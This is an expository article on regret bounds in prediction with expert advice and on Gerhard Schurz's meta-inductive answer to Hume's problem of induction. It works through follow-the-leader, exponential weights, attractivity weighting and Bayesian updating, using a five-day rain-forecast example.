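# Relying on predictors' track records: what regret bounds and meta-induction guarantee

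## Track records, the problem of induction and the prediction game

Prediction from track records means making a forecast from other sources' forecasts when the only guide to their quality is each source's past accuracy. A grid operator may buy tomorrow's wind forecast from several suppliers who keep their methods secret, and an investor may follow analysts whose reasoning she cannot check. Since the late 1980s, machine learning researchers have developed rules for combining such forecasts, under the heading "prediction with expert advice", and have proved limits on how far a user of these rules can fall behind the best forecaster in the group. Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher at the University of Düsseldorf, holds that the same proofs answer David Hume's eighteenth-century problem of induction.

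A predictor is any source of forecasts, such as a person, a statistical model or a rule of thumb like "tomorrow will be like today". The technical literature calls predictors "experts". The learner is whoever combines predictors' forecasts into a forecast of their own, and the pool is the set of predictors whose forecasts and past records the learner can see.

Suppose one predictor in the pool has been right nine times in ten over the past year, while the others have barely beaten chance. Most people would follow that predictor without further thought, but what justifies doing so? Its record covers only past cases, and the next case may differ from them in the respect that made the predictor successful.

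### Why a good record does not vouch for itself

Hume raised the general question in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and more briefly in a book of 1748. In his example, all bread of a certain appearance has nourished us so far, and we expect the next piece to do the same. This is an inductive inference, a step from observed cases to unobserved ones. On the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, it presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume allowed two ways of arguing for that presupposition. A demonstrative argument, which draws on reason alone, cannot establish it, because such arguments prove only what nobody could conceive to be false, and anyone can conceive of a change in the course of nature. A probable argument, which draws on experience, is circular, because it relies on the assumption that experience is a guide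 to what we have not experienced. Hume did not advise anyone to stop making inductive inferences. He attributed them to custom, a kind of natural instinct, and scholars still disagree about how sceptical a conclusion he meant to draw.

In *Crossing Levels*, the philosopher Leah Henderson (2023) restates the dilemma about bread for methods of prediction. A method is reliable if it mostly reaches true conclusions, in the future as well as in the past. We cannot prove by reason alone that a method is reliable, because one that has worked until today could conceivably stop working tomorrow. Its past successes don't establish reliability either, because inferring future successes from them is itself an induction.

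*Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz, 2024) takes up the philosopher Wesley Salmon's example of counter-induction, the policy of predicting the opposite of what past patterns suggest. After a thousand sunrises, a counter-inductivist expects darkness. The policy has a terrible record, but its adherents can argue that because it has failed in the past, it will, by counter-induction, succeed in the future. The circular argument for induction, "Induction has worked, so by induction it will go on working", has the same form. If two contradictory policies can each be justified by their own rules, that kind of justification is no reason to adopt either.

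Restating the problem of induction in terms of probabilities does not solve it. A Bayesian starts from a prior, an assignment of probabilities to the possible courses of events, and revises it as evidence arrives. Schurz objects to the usual claim that enough evidence washes out the prior's influence, because some priors never wash out. If someone treats every sequence of zeros and ones as equally probable, the next digit always has a probability of one half, even after a thousand ones in a row. Other priors do permit learning, but for any finite body of evidence, at least one of them is too biased for that evidence to outweigh its bias.

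### Reichenbach's wager and the clairvoyant

In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction* (1938), Hans Reichenbach accepted both halves of Hume's dilemma but argued that Hume had asked for too much, because an inference can be justified without proving its conclusion true. He compared the situation to that of a physician who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that if there is any remedy, it is an operation. That knowledge is reason enough to operate. Similarly, if we knew that induction would succeed at prediction if any method could, we would have reason to use it even while knowing nothing about our chances of success.

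To turn this into something provable, Reichenbach gave induction a precise aim: to find series of events whose relative frequency converges to a limit. His method, which later writers call the straight rule, takes the frequency observed so far as the estimate of that limit. If it has rained on 30 of 100 days, the estimate is 0.3, and each further day corrects it. Where a limit exists, the estimate must eventually come as close to it as anyone likes and stay that close, because that is what having a limit means. Where none exists, there is nothing to find, and other methods cannot find it either. So induction succeeds if any method does. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, sets out the argument in a table taken from Salmon, which comes to this:

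| | Uniform world | Non-uniform world |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | succeeds | fails |
| Any other method | succeeds or fails | fails |

A minor problem with this is that countless other rules reach the same limit. For instance, one rule adds 10/*n* to the frequency observed after *n* days, and the addition shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. Reichenbach knew this and preferred the straight rule as the simplest and least risky of these rules. A bigger problem is that a limit places no constraint on any finite stretch of events, and all actual forecasting happens in finite stretches.

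The argument fails in the lower right-hand cell of the table, because a sequence can lack a limiting frequency and still be predictable. One example starts with a single 1, followed by two 0s, four 1s and eight 0s, with each block twice as long as the one before. The share of 1s keeps swinging between roughly one third and two thirds, but anyone who has spotted the pattern can predict every digit. Tom Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, regards this as the most destructive objection to Reichenbach, and adds the case of a clairvoyant with perfect foresight, who would not need a pattern. An argument meant to answer Hume cannot assume that there are no clairvoyants, because any confidence we have that there are none comes from experience.

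Reichenbach replied that the clairvoyant's hits and misses also form a series, and that if the clairvoyant is any good, the frequency of hits in it is high. Someone who applied induction to that series would infer that the hits will continue. This shows that an inductivist could recognise a successful clairvoyant, but not that the inductivist could predict as well as one. The straight rule can also give conflicting chances for the same event. Applied to the weather, it may yield a 0.3 chance of rain, while applied to the record of a clairvoyant who has just announced rain, it may yield a chance close to 1. Reichenbach gave no procedure for reconciling the two, and Sterkenburg doubts that the straight rule alone could supply one.

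The repair begins by separating the two uses of induction, a distinction that the philosopher Brian Skyrms drew. Object-induction projects observed patterns of events into the future. If it has rained on three days in ten, an object-inductivist expects rain about that often. Meta-induction favours predictors according to their success so far. If one almanac has beaten another, a meta-inductivist gives it more weight. No one can prove that object-induction will do as well as a clairvoyant, but if a clairvoyant outperforms everyone, a meta-inductivist can come to rely on the clairvoyant's forecasts. The clairvoyant must be accessible, which for Schurz means that the learner can see the forecasts and keep score, but need not understand how the predictor arrives at them.

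The aim also changes from reliability to optimality. Schurz counts a method as reliable only if its success exceeds some threshold above that of random guessing. Nobody can guarantee this in advance, since every method fails in some conceivable worlds. A method is optimal if it does about as well as the best available predictor in every possible course of events. This is possible even in worlds where every method fails, because the best available predictor also does poorly there and is easy to match. An optimal method can therefore be wrong most of the time.

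### The prediction game

Whether any form of meta-induction is optimal is a mathematical question, but to ask it we have to specify what the learner sees and when. Schurz and the machine-learning researchers do this with a repeated game. The game starts with a pool of predictors and a way of scoring forecasts. Each round has four steps.

1. Every predictor in the pool issues a forecast of the next event, and the learner sees all of these forecasts.
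2. The learner issues its own forecast, using the pool's forecasts and the records to date in any way it likes.
3. The event happens, and everyone learns the outcome.
4. The learner and each predictor incur a loss, which they add to their running totals.

In the simplest useful version, the outcome is 1 or 0, say rain or no rain, and a forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as the probability of rain. The loss measures how bad a forecast was once the outcome is known. One common choice is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so a forecast of 0.8 has a loss of 0.2 if it rains and 0.8 if it stays dry. Another is the squared difference. Under both, the loss in a single round is between 0 and 1.

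Write Lₙ(P) for predictor P's total loss after *n* rounds. The learner's regret against P is the difference between the two totals:

Rₙ(P) = Lₙ(learner) − Lₙ(P)

Positive regret means the learner would have done better by copying P from the start. Schurz usually uses scores equal to one minus the loss, so a high "success rate" in his papers corresponds to a low average loss.

Five days of rain forecasts from two predictors, A and B, illustrate how losses are tallied. The learner simply averages the two forecasts each day. Each loss is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome.

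| Round | Outcome | A: forecast | A: loss | B: forecast | B: loss | Learner: forecast | Learner: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain (1) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | dry (0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | rain (1) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 4 | rain (1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | dry (0) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
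| Total | | | 1.4 | | 1.6 | | 1.50 |

The learner's regret is 1.50 − 1.4 = 0.10 against A and 1.50 − 1.6 = −0.10 against B, so it did slightly worse than A and slightly better than B. After three rounds, B had led with a total of 0.7 to A's 1.0, and the learner, at 0.85, had a regret of 0.15 against B. B's bad forecast in the fourth round reversed the order. The "best predictor" in the comparison is the one that is best in hindsight, and nobody in the game knows during play which one that will be.

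Over the five rounds, A beat B by 0.04 per round. If that margin persisted, a learner using the plain average would fall behind A by 0.02 per round, so its regret would grow from 0.10 after five rounds to 20 after a thousand, and would keep growing without limit. A learner that ignores the records can never close such a gap. Optimality requires that the learner's regret against the best predictor, divided by the number of rounds, shrink to zero or below on every sequence of outcomes. Sterkenburg notes that this is a weak requirement, because a learner can meet it and still perform terribly up to any finite date. A stronger requirement is a regret bound, a proved upper limit on regret after any given number of rounds that depends only on that number and the size of the pool. Rules that shift weight towards predictors with smaller losses can meet both requirements.

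### What "distribution-free" means

Statisticians usually start from a model of how the data arise, for example that each day's weather is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and their guarantees hold if the model is right. Regret bounds need no such model. *How to Use Expert Advice*, by Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, analyses the worst case and assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise. Such a guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it holds for every individual sequence, whether it came from a steady process, one that changed halfway through, or no describable process at all. Schurz stresses that it covers worlds with clairvoyants and with predictors who try to deceive the learner, as well as chaotic worlds in which the ranking of the predictors never settles.

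This is a strong property, but it is easy to read too much into it. The learner needs no assumptions about the outcomes, but the rules of the game still apply. Losses must lie within a fixed range, and the learner must see the forecasts before it commits itself and the outcome afterwards.

The property also does not make anyone's forecasts good. An opponent could look at the learner's forecast in each round and then bring about whichever outcome the learner thought less likely. The learner's absolute loss would then be at least one half in every round. The regret bound would still hold, so no predictor in the pool could have averaged a loss much below one half either. The bound also limits only the learner's total loss over all the rounds played, so the current leader may still do badly in the next round.

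The game also narrows Hume's question, because it covers only forecasts of the next event, whereas scientists also infer general laws. The statistician Philip Dawid, who proposed much the same framework in 1984, conceded that data may arrive all at once instead of in a natural order. Sterkenburg accepts that prediction may be only part of science, but he points to an opposing tradition, now fashionable in machine learning, which holds that scientific inference is ultimately prediction.

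Within this framework, Schurz answers Hume in two steps. First, he appeals to a mathematical proof that a certain form of meta-induction is optimal among all the predictors accessible to the learner. The proof uses no premises about the future. Second, he observes that object-inductive methods, above all those of science, have so far been more successful than their non-inductive rivals, and concludes that meta-induction justifies continuing to favour them.

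## Choosing a rule for combining predictors

The learner needs a rule for turning the predictors' track records and current forecasts into its own forecast. K is the number of predictors in the pool, T is the total number of rounds, and *n* is the number of rounds played so far.

### Following the leader

The simplest rule is to follow the leader, which means copying whichever predictor has the smallest total loss so far. Schurz calls it "imitate the best". On the five days of rain forecasts in the earlier table, a learner who begins with A and then follows the leader copies A, A, B, B and A. The learner's total loss is 1.8, which is worse than A's 1.4, B's 1.6 and the plain average's 1.5. Whenever a leader loses its lead, the follower is still copying it in that round, and so takes the loss that causes the change.

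If the lead changes often, these losses can outweigh everything else. Suppose ten analysts issue yes-or-no forecasts and take turns being wrong, the first on day 1, the second on day 2, and so on, repeating every ten days. A learner who copies the current leader and breaks ties in the same order will copy the first analyst on day 1, the second on day 2, and so on, and be wrong every day. After 100 days, each analyst has made 10 errors and the learner has made 100.

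Two predictors are enough to produce the failure. Suppose one always forecasts 1, the other always forecasts 0, and an opponent picks each outcome after seeing which of them the learner copies. The learner then errs in all T rounds. Exactly one predictor errs in each round, so their errors add up to T, and at least one of them errs no more than T/2 times. The learner's regret is therefore at least T/2, and its average regret never falls below one half. The learner can also err in every round without an opponent. If it copies "always 1" whenever the two predictors are tied, this happens on the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., even though that sequence is easy to predict.

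Schurz proved in 2008 that following the leader works if, from some round *m* onwards, one predictor is always ahead of all the others. The learner can then lose ground to that predictor only before round *m*, and by at most 1 per round, so after *n* rounds its average loss exceeds the best predictor's by at most *m*/*n*. The philosopher Paul Thorn, who restates the theorem in *Wise Crowds, Clever Meta-Inductivists*, calls the assumption of a lasting leader rather strong. A learner also cannot know during play whether round *m* has come.

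*Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) shows more generally that the regret from following the leader is at most the number of times another predictor overtakes the leader. If each predictor's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and one predictor has the lowest mean, the leader is almost certainly overtaken only finitely many times, so total regret stays bounded however long the game lasts. This is a better guarantee than any cautious rule has in the worst case, but it depends on an inductive assumption about the losses, which an answer to Hume cannot use.

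Frequent changes of leader do little harm if successive leaders make nearly the same forecast. If the pool contains every constant forecast between 0 and 1 and is scored by squared loss, the leader is always the average of the outcomes so far, so following the leader amounts to Reichenbach's straight rule. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) proves that this rule's regret against the best constant forecast is at most 8(1 + ln T) on every sequence. The leader may change in every round, but the changes shrink over time. If the pool contains only "always 0" and "always 1", each change takes the learner from one extreme to the other.

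### Why yes-or-no forecasts are the hard case

Every deterministic rule for yes-or-no forecasts, not only following the leader, can make at least twice as many errors as the better of the two constant predictors. Past outcomes determine the rule's next forecast, so anyone who knows the rule can write down in advance a sequence of outcomes that contradicts every forecast. Over T rounds, the learner makes T errors on this sequence, while one of the constant predictors makes at most T/2.

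Deterministic rules can still achieve something. If the learner knows that some predictor in the pool never errs, it can take a majority vote among those that have not yet erred. Every mistake by the learner eliminates at least half of the remaining voters, so it makes at most log₂ K mistakes, or three with ten predictors. Without such knowledge, the learner can reduce the weight of a predictor that errs instead of removing it. In the weighted majority algorithm, which Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994, the side with more total weight wins the vote, and the learner multiplies the weight of each predictor that erred by a factor β between 0 and 1. Ortner (2022), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Meta-Induction*, gives the resulting bound, where *m* now stands for the number of mistakes by the best predictor:

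learner's mistakes ≤ [ln K + *m* ln(1/β)] / ln[2/(1 + β)]

With β = 1/2 and ten predictors, this is about 2.4*m* + 8. Moving β closer to 1 lowers the multiplier of *m* towards 2, but never below it. For deterministic yes-or-no forecasts, the two constant predictors force a regret of T/2. Ortner's claim that a suitable β yields a regret that grows only with the square root of T therefore can't be right for these forecasts, and neither can the claim in Schurz's *In Search for Optimal Methods* (2023) that the rule has bounds as good as those for averaging.

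A learner can avoid this problem by hedging if forecasts can be any number between 0 and 1. When two constant predictors have equal records, it can forecast 0.5. It then loses 0.5 whatever the outcome, which is no worse than the predictors' average loss, so an opponent gains nothing by choosing the outcome.

A learner who has to say yes or no can hedge by randomising. If the weighted average of the pool's forecasts is 0.7, the learner says yes with probability 0.7. The probability of an error then equals the absolute loss of the forecast 0.7, so bounds on absolute loss are also bounds on the expected number of errors. This works only if the outcome does not depend on the learner's random draw. Schurz considers that restriction unacceptable in a solution to Hume's problem, so he instead proposes a group of *k* meta-inductivists who split their yes-or-no forecasts in proportions as close as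 possible to the weighted average. Rounding the proportions adds at most 1/(2*k*) to the group's average loss. The guarantee then covers only the group's average, and any one member may do much worse. Sterkenburg finds it more general and more elegant to let a single learner issue probabilities, and the rules below do so.

Hedging pays because of a property of the loss. A loss is convex if averaging two forecasts never costs more than averaging their losses. For any forecasts *x* and *x′*, any outcome *y* and any weight *w* between 0 and 1,

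loss(*wx* + (1 − *w*)*x′*, *y*) ≤ *w* · loss(*x*, *y*) + (1 − *w*) · loss(*x′*, *y*)

On the fourth day of the rain example, A forecast 0.9, B forecast 0.3, and it rained. Their squared losses were 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25, but their average forecast of 0.6 has a squared loss of 0.16. Absolute loss is also convex, but with yes-or-no outcomes the loss of the average forecast always equals the average of the individual losses. Counting errors after rounding each forecast to yes or no is not convex. If it rains after forecasts of 0.1 and 0.6, only the first rounds to an error, so the average loss is 0.5. The average forecast of 0.35 also rounds to an error, so its loss is 1.

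### Exponential weights and the proof of their bound

A plain average spreads reliance across the predictors but ignores their track records. Exponential weighting, also called Hedge, uses the track records without relying on a single predictor. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) traces the rule to work by Vovk in 1990 and by Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994.

1. Before the first round, give every predictor a weight of 1.
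2. In each round, multiply each predictor's forecast by its weight, add up the results and divide by the total weight. This is the learner's forecast.
3. After the outcome, multiply each predictor's weight by e^(−η × its loss in that round).

After *n* rounds, the weight of predictor P is therefore e^(−ηLₙ(P)). The learning rate η, a positive number, determines how strongly losses reduce the weights. A loss of 1 reduces a predictor's weight by about 35% at η = 0.43 and by about 13% at η = 0.14. As η approaches zero, the rule turns into the plain average, and as η grows without limit, it turns into following the leader. On the five rain days with η = 1, the learner's total loss is 1.56, between the plain average's 1.5 and the follower's 1.8.

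The proof of the bound tracks the pool's total weight, which falls whenever the learner incurs a loss but can never fall below the weight of the best predictor. W(t) is the total weight after round t, L is the learner's total loss over all T rounds, and L* is the best predictor's total loss.

At the start, every weight is 1, so W(0) = K. At the end, the best predictor alone has weight e^(−ηL*), and the other weights are positive, so W(T) is at least that large. Taking logarithms,

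ln[W(T)/W(0)] ≥ −ηL* − ln K

Now consider a single round t. Dividing every weight by the total gives shares that add up to 1. Each weight shrinks by the factor e^(−η × loss), so the ratio W(t)/W(t − 1) is the average of these factors, weighted by the shares. Hoeffding's lemma limits such averages. For any quantity X between 0 and 1, the average of e^(−ηX) is at most e^(−η × average of X + η²/8). The losses lie between 0 and 1, so

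ln[W(t)/W(t − 1)] ≤ −η × (weighted average of the predictors' losses) + η²/8

At this point the proof needs convexity. The learner's forecast is the weighted average of the predictors' forecasts, so the learner's loss is at most the weighted average of their losses. Putting the learner's loss in its place can only raise the right-hand side, or leave it unchanged:

ln[W(t)/W(t − 1)] ≤ −η × (learner's loss in round t) + η²/8

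Adding up these inequalities for all T rounds gives

ln[W(T)/W(0)] ≤ −ηL + η²T/8

The same logarithm now has a lower and an upper limit, so −ηL* − ln K ≤ −ηL + η²T/8. Dividing by η and rearranging yields the regret bound:

L − L* ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8

The term (ln K)/η is large when the learner reacts too slowly to tell the predictors apart, and ηT/8 is large when it overreacts to individual rounds. The two terms are equal, and their sum is smallest, at η = √(8 ln K/T). The bound is then

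L − L* ≤ √(T ln K/2)

For ten predictors and 100 rounds, the best learning rate is 0.43 and the learner's excess loss is at most 10.7, or 0.107 per round. For 1,000 rounds, the best rate is 0.14 and the excess is at most 33.9, or 0.034 per round. The bound on total excess loss grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average excess per round tends to zero. Adding predictors raises the bound slowly, because it depends on the number of predictors, K, only through the logarithm of K. Going from ten predictors to a thousand raises the bound over 1,000 rounds from 33.9 to 58.8.

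The bound is distribution-free because its proof requires no assumption about how the outcomes arise. But it compares the learner's losses with those the predictors actually incurred, which may not be the right comparison when outcomes depend on which predictor the learner follows.

According to an exercise in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook, a learner who uses exponential weights with a fixed learning rate can match but never beat the best predictor's total loss when the loss is absolute and outcomes are yes-or-no. With squared loss, the learner can sometimes beat the best predictor, because averaging predictions can itself reduce the loss.

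### Attractivity weighting

Schurz's original answer to Hume, published in 2008, uses different weights. A predictor's attractivity is the amount by which it has outdone the learner, which is the learner's regret against it. Attractivity weighting gives each predictor a weight proportional to this amount and gives nothing to predictors that have not outdone the learner:

weight of P after *n* rounds = max(0, Rₙ(P)) / (sum of max(0, Rₙ(Q)) over all predictors Q in the pool)

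The learner then forecasts the weighted average. If no predictor is ahead of the learner, the formula would divide by zero, so *Meta-inductive Probability Aggregation and Optimal Scoring* (Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz) gives all predictors equal weight. With *K* predictors and any convex loss between 0 and 1, the learner's average loss after *n* rounds is at most the best predictor's plus √(*K*/*n*). For ten predictors, that allows an excess of 0.316 per round after 100 rounds and 0.1 per round after 1,000.

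The published proof of this bound relied on a general theorem that does not apply here. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi acknowledged this in their errata of September 2006 and replaced the bound with one larger by a factor of √2. The original bound is still correct, as a direct argument shows. Let R⁺ be the learner's regret against a predictor if that regret is positive, and zero otherwise, and let S be the sum of the squares of R⁺ over all K predictors. If the regret against a predictor changes by *r* in the next round, the square of its R⁺ grows by at most 2R⁺*r* + *r*². Because the weights are proportional to R⁺, the sum of the terms R⁺*r* over the pool is proportional to the learner's loss minus the weighted average of the predictors' losses, which by convexity is zero or negative. (If every R⁺ is zero, so are these terms.) That leaves the sum of the *r*², and since each *r* lies between −1 and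 1, S grows by at most K per round. After *n* rounds S is at most K*n*, so no regret can exceed √(K*n*), which is √(K/*n*) per round.

Attractivity weighting needs no learning rate or advance knowledge of T, and it gives zero weight to predictors that have done worse than the learner. Its guarantee is weaker for large pools, since the bound grows with the square root of K instead of its logarithm. With a thousand predictors and a thousand rounds, the bound on the average excess loss is 1, which guarantees nothing. Weighting by a higher power of the regrets makes the dependence on K logarithmic, but requires choosing the power.

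The rule can also behave much like following the leader in the early rounds, when only one predictor may be ahead of the learner. On the five rain days, it puts all the weight on A in round 2 and on B in round 4, and ends with a total loss of 1.93, the highest of the rules so far. But five rounds are too few to rank the rules, and Schurz notes that on regular sequences these weights have slightly smaller short-run regrets than exponential ones.

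Schurz's more recent papers use the name "attractivity" for a different formula, in which the weight is an exponential function of the regret. The learner's own total loss contributes the same factor to every weight and cancels out, so this version is the same as exponential weights. With K predictors, it guarantees that the learner's average loss after *n* rounds exceeds the best predictor's by at most about 1.77√(ln K/*n*), even if the total number of rounds isn't known in advance. *The Impact of Meta-Induction* (2021) gives a value of 0.0023 for nearly the same bound with ten predictors and 1,000 rounds, but this calculation omits the square root and the constant. The correct value is about 0.085.

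### Bayesian updating as a special case

To weight predictors by their records, Bayesians multiply each predictor's prior probability by the probability that the predictor gave to what then happened. This is exponential weighting for one particular loss.

The logarithmic loss of a forecast is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 0.8 for rain has a loss of 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it stays dry. Because logarithms turn products into sums, a predictor's total logarithmic loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the entire sequence of outcomes. With η = 1, its exponential weight is e^(−total loss), which equals that probability. If all K predictors start with a prior probability of 1/K, their posterior probabilities under Bayes's rule are proportional to these weights, so exponential weighting and Bayesian updating give the same normalized weights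 and the same forecasts.

The proof of the regret bound takes only a line or two. The Bayesian learner's probability for the whole sequence is the average of the K predictors' probabilities for it. An average of K positive numbers is at least 1/K times the largest of them. Taking −ln of both sides,

L ≤ L* + ln K

With ten predictors, total regret is therefore at most 2.3, even after a million rounds. In the rain example, A gave the five-day sequence a probability of 0.181 and B gave it 0.104. The Bayesian learner's probability is the average, 0.143. Its logarithmic loss is 1.95 and A's is 1.71, so its regret is 0.24, below the two-predictor bound of 0.69. If the learner starts with unequal priors, its regret against each predictor P is at most −ln(prior of P), so the bound is higher for predictors it initially thought less plausible.

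Bayesians usually interpret each predictor's weight as a degree of belief that the predictor describes the true source of the data. The bound does not depend on that interpretation, and it holds even if no predictor describes the data well.

Logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so the earlier proof does not cover it. A predictor that gives probability 0 to something that happens has an infinite loss and permanently loses all its weight. The bound of 2.3 for logarithmic loss and the bound of 33.9 for absolute loss are in different units, so a learner cannot reduce its absolute losses just by reporting them on a different scale.

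With squared loss, which stays between 0 and 1, regret also need not grow with T. Exponential weights with η = 1/2 keep it below 2 ln K, or 4.6 with ten predictors. Vovk's more elaborate aggregating algorithm lowers this bound to (ln K)/2, or 1.15, by replacing the weighted average with a different formula for combining forecasts. In both cases the curvature of the loss eliminates the term ηT/8 that Hoeffding's lemma adds in the general proof. Absolute loss with yes-or-no outcomes has no curvature, and no rule can keep its regret from growing with T.

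### Why no rule can do better in general

To see this, suppose that tosses of a fair coin determine the outcomes, and that each of K predictors also forecasts 0 or 1 by tossing a coin of its own. Whatever the learner does, its expected absolute loss is one half per round, or T/2 in all. Each predictor expects T/2 as well, but their actual totals scatter around that number with a standard deviation of √T/2. Some predictor will be luckier than the rest. When K and T are large, the luckiest of K predictors comes in about √(2 ln K) standard deviations below the mean, so its total loss is about

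T/2 − √(T ln K/2)

The learner's expected regret is therefore about √(T ln K/2). An average cannot exceed all the numbers that go into it, so at least one sequence of outcomes and forecasts must produce a regret that large. This is exactly the bound for exponential weights, so no rule can improve on that bound for all bounded convex losses and pools of every size, not even by a constant factor. In this example, the best predictor in hindsight beats the learner only by luck.

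There is a gap between the two results when the pool is small. The luckiest of ten coin-tossers is on average about 1.54 standard deviations ahead, or roughly 24 over 1,000 rounds, while the bound for exponential weights is 33.9. For the two constant predictors, Thomas Cover calculated the smallest worst-case regret that any rule can achieve. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi report it as approximately √(T/(2π)), or 12.6 over 1,000 rounds, compared with a bound of 18.6 for exponential weights.

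### Choosing a rule and a learning rate

The table compares worst-case regrets for a pool of ten predictors, with the average per round in brackets. The figure for following the leader comes from the example of the ten analysts on a rota.

| Rule | Loss | Total regret | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the leader | bounded | can reach T(1 − 1/K) | 90 (0.9) | 900 (0.9) |
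| Exponential weights, T known | bounded, convex | at most √(T ln K/2) | 10.7 (0.107) | 33.9 (0.034) |
| Exponential weights, T unknown | bounded, convex | at most √(T ln K) | 15.2 (0.152) | 48.0 (0.048) |
| Attractivity weighting | bounded, convex | at most √(KT) | 31.6 (0.316) | 100 (0.1) |
| Bayesian updating | logarithmic | at most ln K | 2.3 (0.023) | 2.3 (0.002) |

Exponential weights are the best default for most purposes. They have the strongest general guarantee and work well with large pools. The weights depend only on the predictors' losses, not on the learner's own past forecasts, so anyone with the records can recompute them. Bayesian updating is preferable when the forecasts are probabilities and logarithmic loss is a sensible way to score them. Attractivity weighting suits a small pool and a learner who does not want to set any parameters. All of these guarantees compare the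 learner with a single predictor that is fixed for the whole game. If the best predictor changes during the game, matching it requires a different way of updating the weights.

A learner who doesn't know how long the game will last cannot calculate the best fixed learning rate. One remedy, the doubling trick, is to restart in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each time using the learning rate that suits the number of rounds until the next restart. This multiplies the regret bound by about 3.4, to 116 for ten predictors and 1,000 rounds, and discards the predictors' track records at every restart.

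Lowering the learning rate gradually works better. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) sets η = 2√(ln K/t) in round t, which guarantees a regret of at most √(T ln K) for every T. Not knowing T therefore raises the bound by a factor of √2, from 33.9 to 48.0. It was still an open question whether a smaller increase was possible when *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (2020) settled the case of two predictors. The best achievable bound in that case is about 0.65√T, so at least for two predictors, some rule improves on the 0.83√T bound for exponential weights.

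Treating every round as if it were the last works for exponential weights but not for every rule. *Towards Minimax Online Learning with Unknown Time Horizon* (2013) reports that if a learner does this with the rule that is exactly optimal for a known T, an opponent can make its regret grow in proportion to T. *A parameter-free hedging algorithm* (2009) avoids the issue with NormalHedge, a rule that has no learning rate. Its guarantee against the single best predictor is somewhat weaker, but it also limits the learner's regret against the top tenth of the pool, or any other top fraction, and the learner doesn't have to choose the fraction in advance.

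Preparing for the worst case may also be a mistake. If the best predictor's total loss L* is small, and the learner knows it, a higher learning rate lowers the regret bound to √(2L* ln K) + ln K. For ten predictors and a best total loss of 20 over 1,000 rounds, that is 11.9 instead of 33.9. Nobody knows L* before the end of the game, so the AdaHedge algorithm of de Rooij and colleagues sets the learning rate from what has happened so far. It begins by following the leader, keeps a running total of how much loss its reactions to individual rounds may have added, and lowers the learning rate as that total grows. In the worst case the main term of its bound is √(T ln K), the same as for the gradual schedule, but the bound is much smaller when the best predictor is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

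That still leaves a gap on easy sequences, where following the leader may have almost no regret. De Rooij and colleagues show that combining following the leader and exponential weights through a second layer of exponential weights doesn't close this gap, because the second layer has its own regret bound, which grows with √T and can outweigh what the better of the two rules saves. Their algorithm, FlipFlop, instead alternates between following the leader and AdaHedge. Its regret is at most a constant multiple of the regret from following the leader, and also at most a constant multiple of AdaHedge's worst-case bound.

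## Choosing the pool of predictors and the measure of error

Every bound so far compares the learner with the best predictor in the pool, so a learner can meet the bound and still predict badly if the whole pool is poor. Suppose the pool consists of ten coin-tossers and excludes a meteorologist whose average absolute loss is 0.1. A learner using exponential weights will do about as well as the best coin-tosser, whose average loss is close to one half. It will therefore fall behind the meteorologist by about 0.4 per round for as long as the game lasts, and no regret bound limits that gap.

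Adding the meteorologist as an eleventh predictor would have raised the regret bound over 1,000 rounds only from 33.9 to 34.6. Such an addition lowers the upper bound on the learner's total loss if the new predictor beats the previous best by more than 0.7 over all the rounds, and raises it by only 0.7 if the new predictor is useless. Even with a million predictors, the regret is at most 83.1, or 0.083 per round. A learner who is unsure whether a predictor belongs in the pool should therefore usually include it.

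The regret bound grows this slowly with the size of the pool only if the learner sees every predictor's forecast in every round. A learner who has to pay for forecasts may consult only one source per round and never find out how the others would have done. Machine learning researchers call this a multi-armed bandit problem. Ortner reports that no rule can then guarantee a regret below the order of √(KT), so the best possible bound grows with the square root of K instead of its logarithm. Exp3, which adapts exponential weights to this problem, has a bound of 398 on its expected regret for ten sources and 1,000 rounds. With a hundred sources, the bound exceeds 1,000, so it guarantees nothing.

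If nine of ten suppliers resell the same forecast, equal weights give that forecast 90% of the initial total. The learner can instead choose unequal initial weights, and its regret against a predictor with share *w* of the total is then at most ln(1/*w*)/η + ηT/8. At the learning rate η that suits ten predictors and T = 1,000 rounds, the bound is 22.1 for a predictor that starts with half of the weight, 33.9 for one with a tenth, and 50.9 for one with a hundredth.

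A learner may also want to try new predictors without doing much worse than a trusted one. Ortner describes a rule for this, (A,B)-Prod, in which B is the trusted method and A could be exponential weights over a large pool. The rule keeps B's weight constant and adjusts A's weight according to how A has done relative to B. The learner's total loss never exceeds B's by more than 2 ln 2, or about 1.4. In exchange, the bound on its excess loss relative to A is weaker, at 2√(T ln T) over T rounds, or about 166 when T is 1,000.

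### Infinitely many methods and growing pools

There are infinitely many conceivable methods of prediction. In *Can the Best-Alternative-Justification solve Hume's Problem?*, Arnold (2010) objected that Schurz's approach fails when the number of predictors is infinite, and doubted that it could fully solve the problem of induction.

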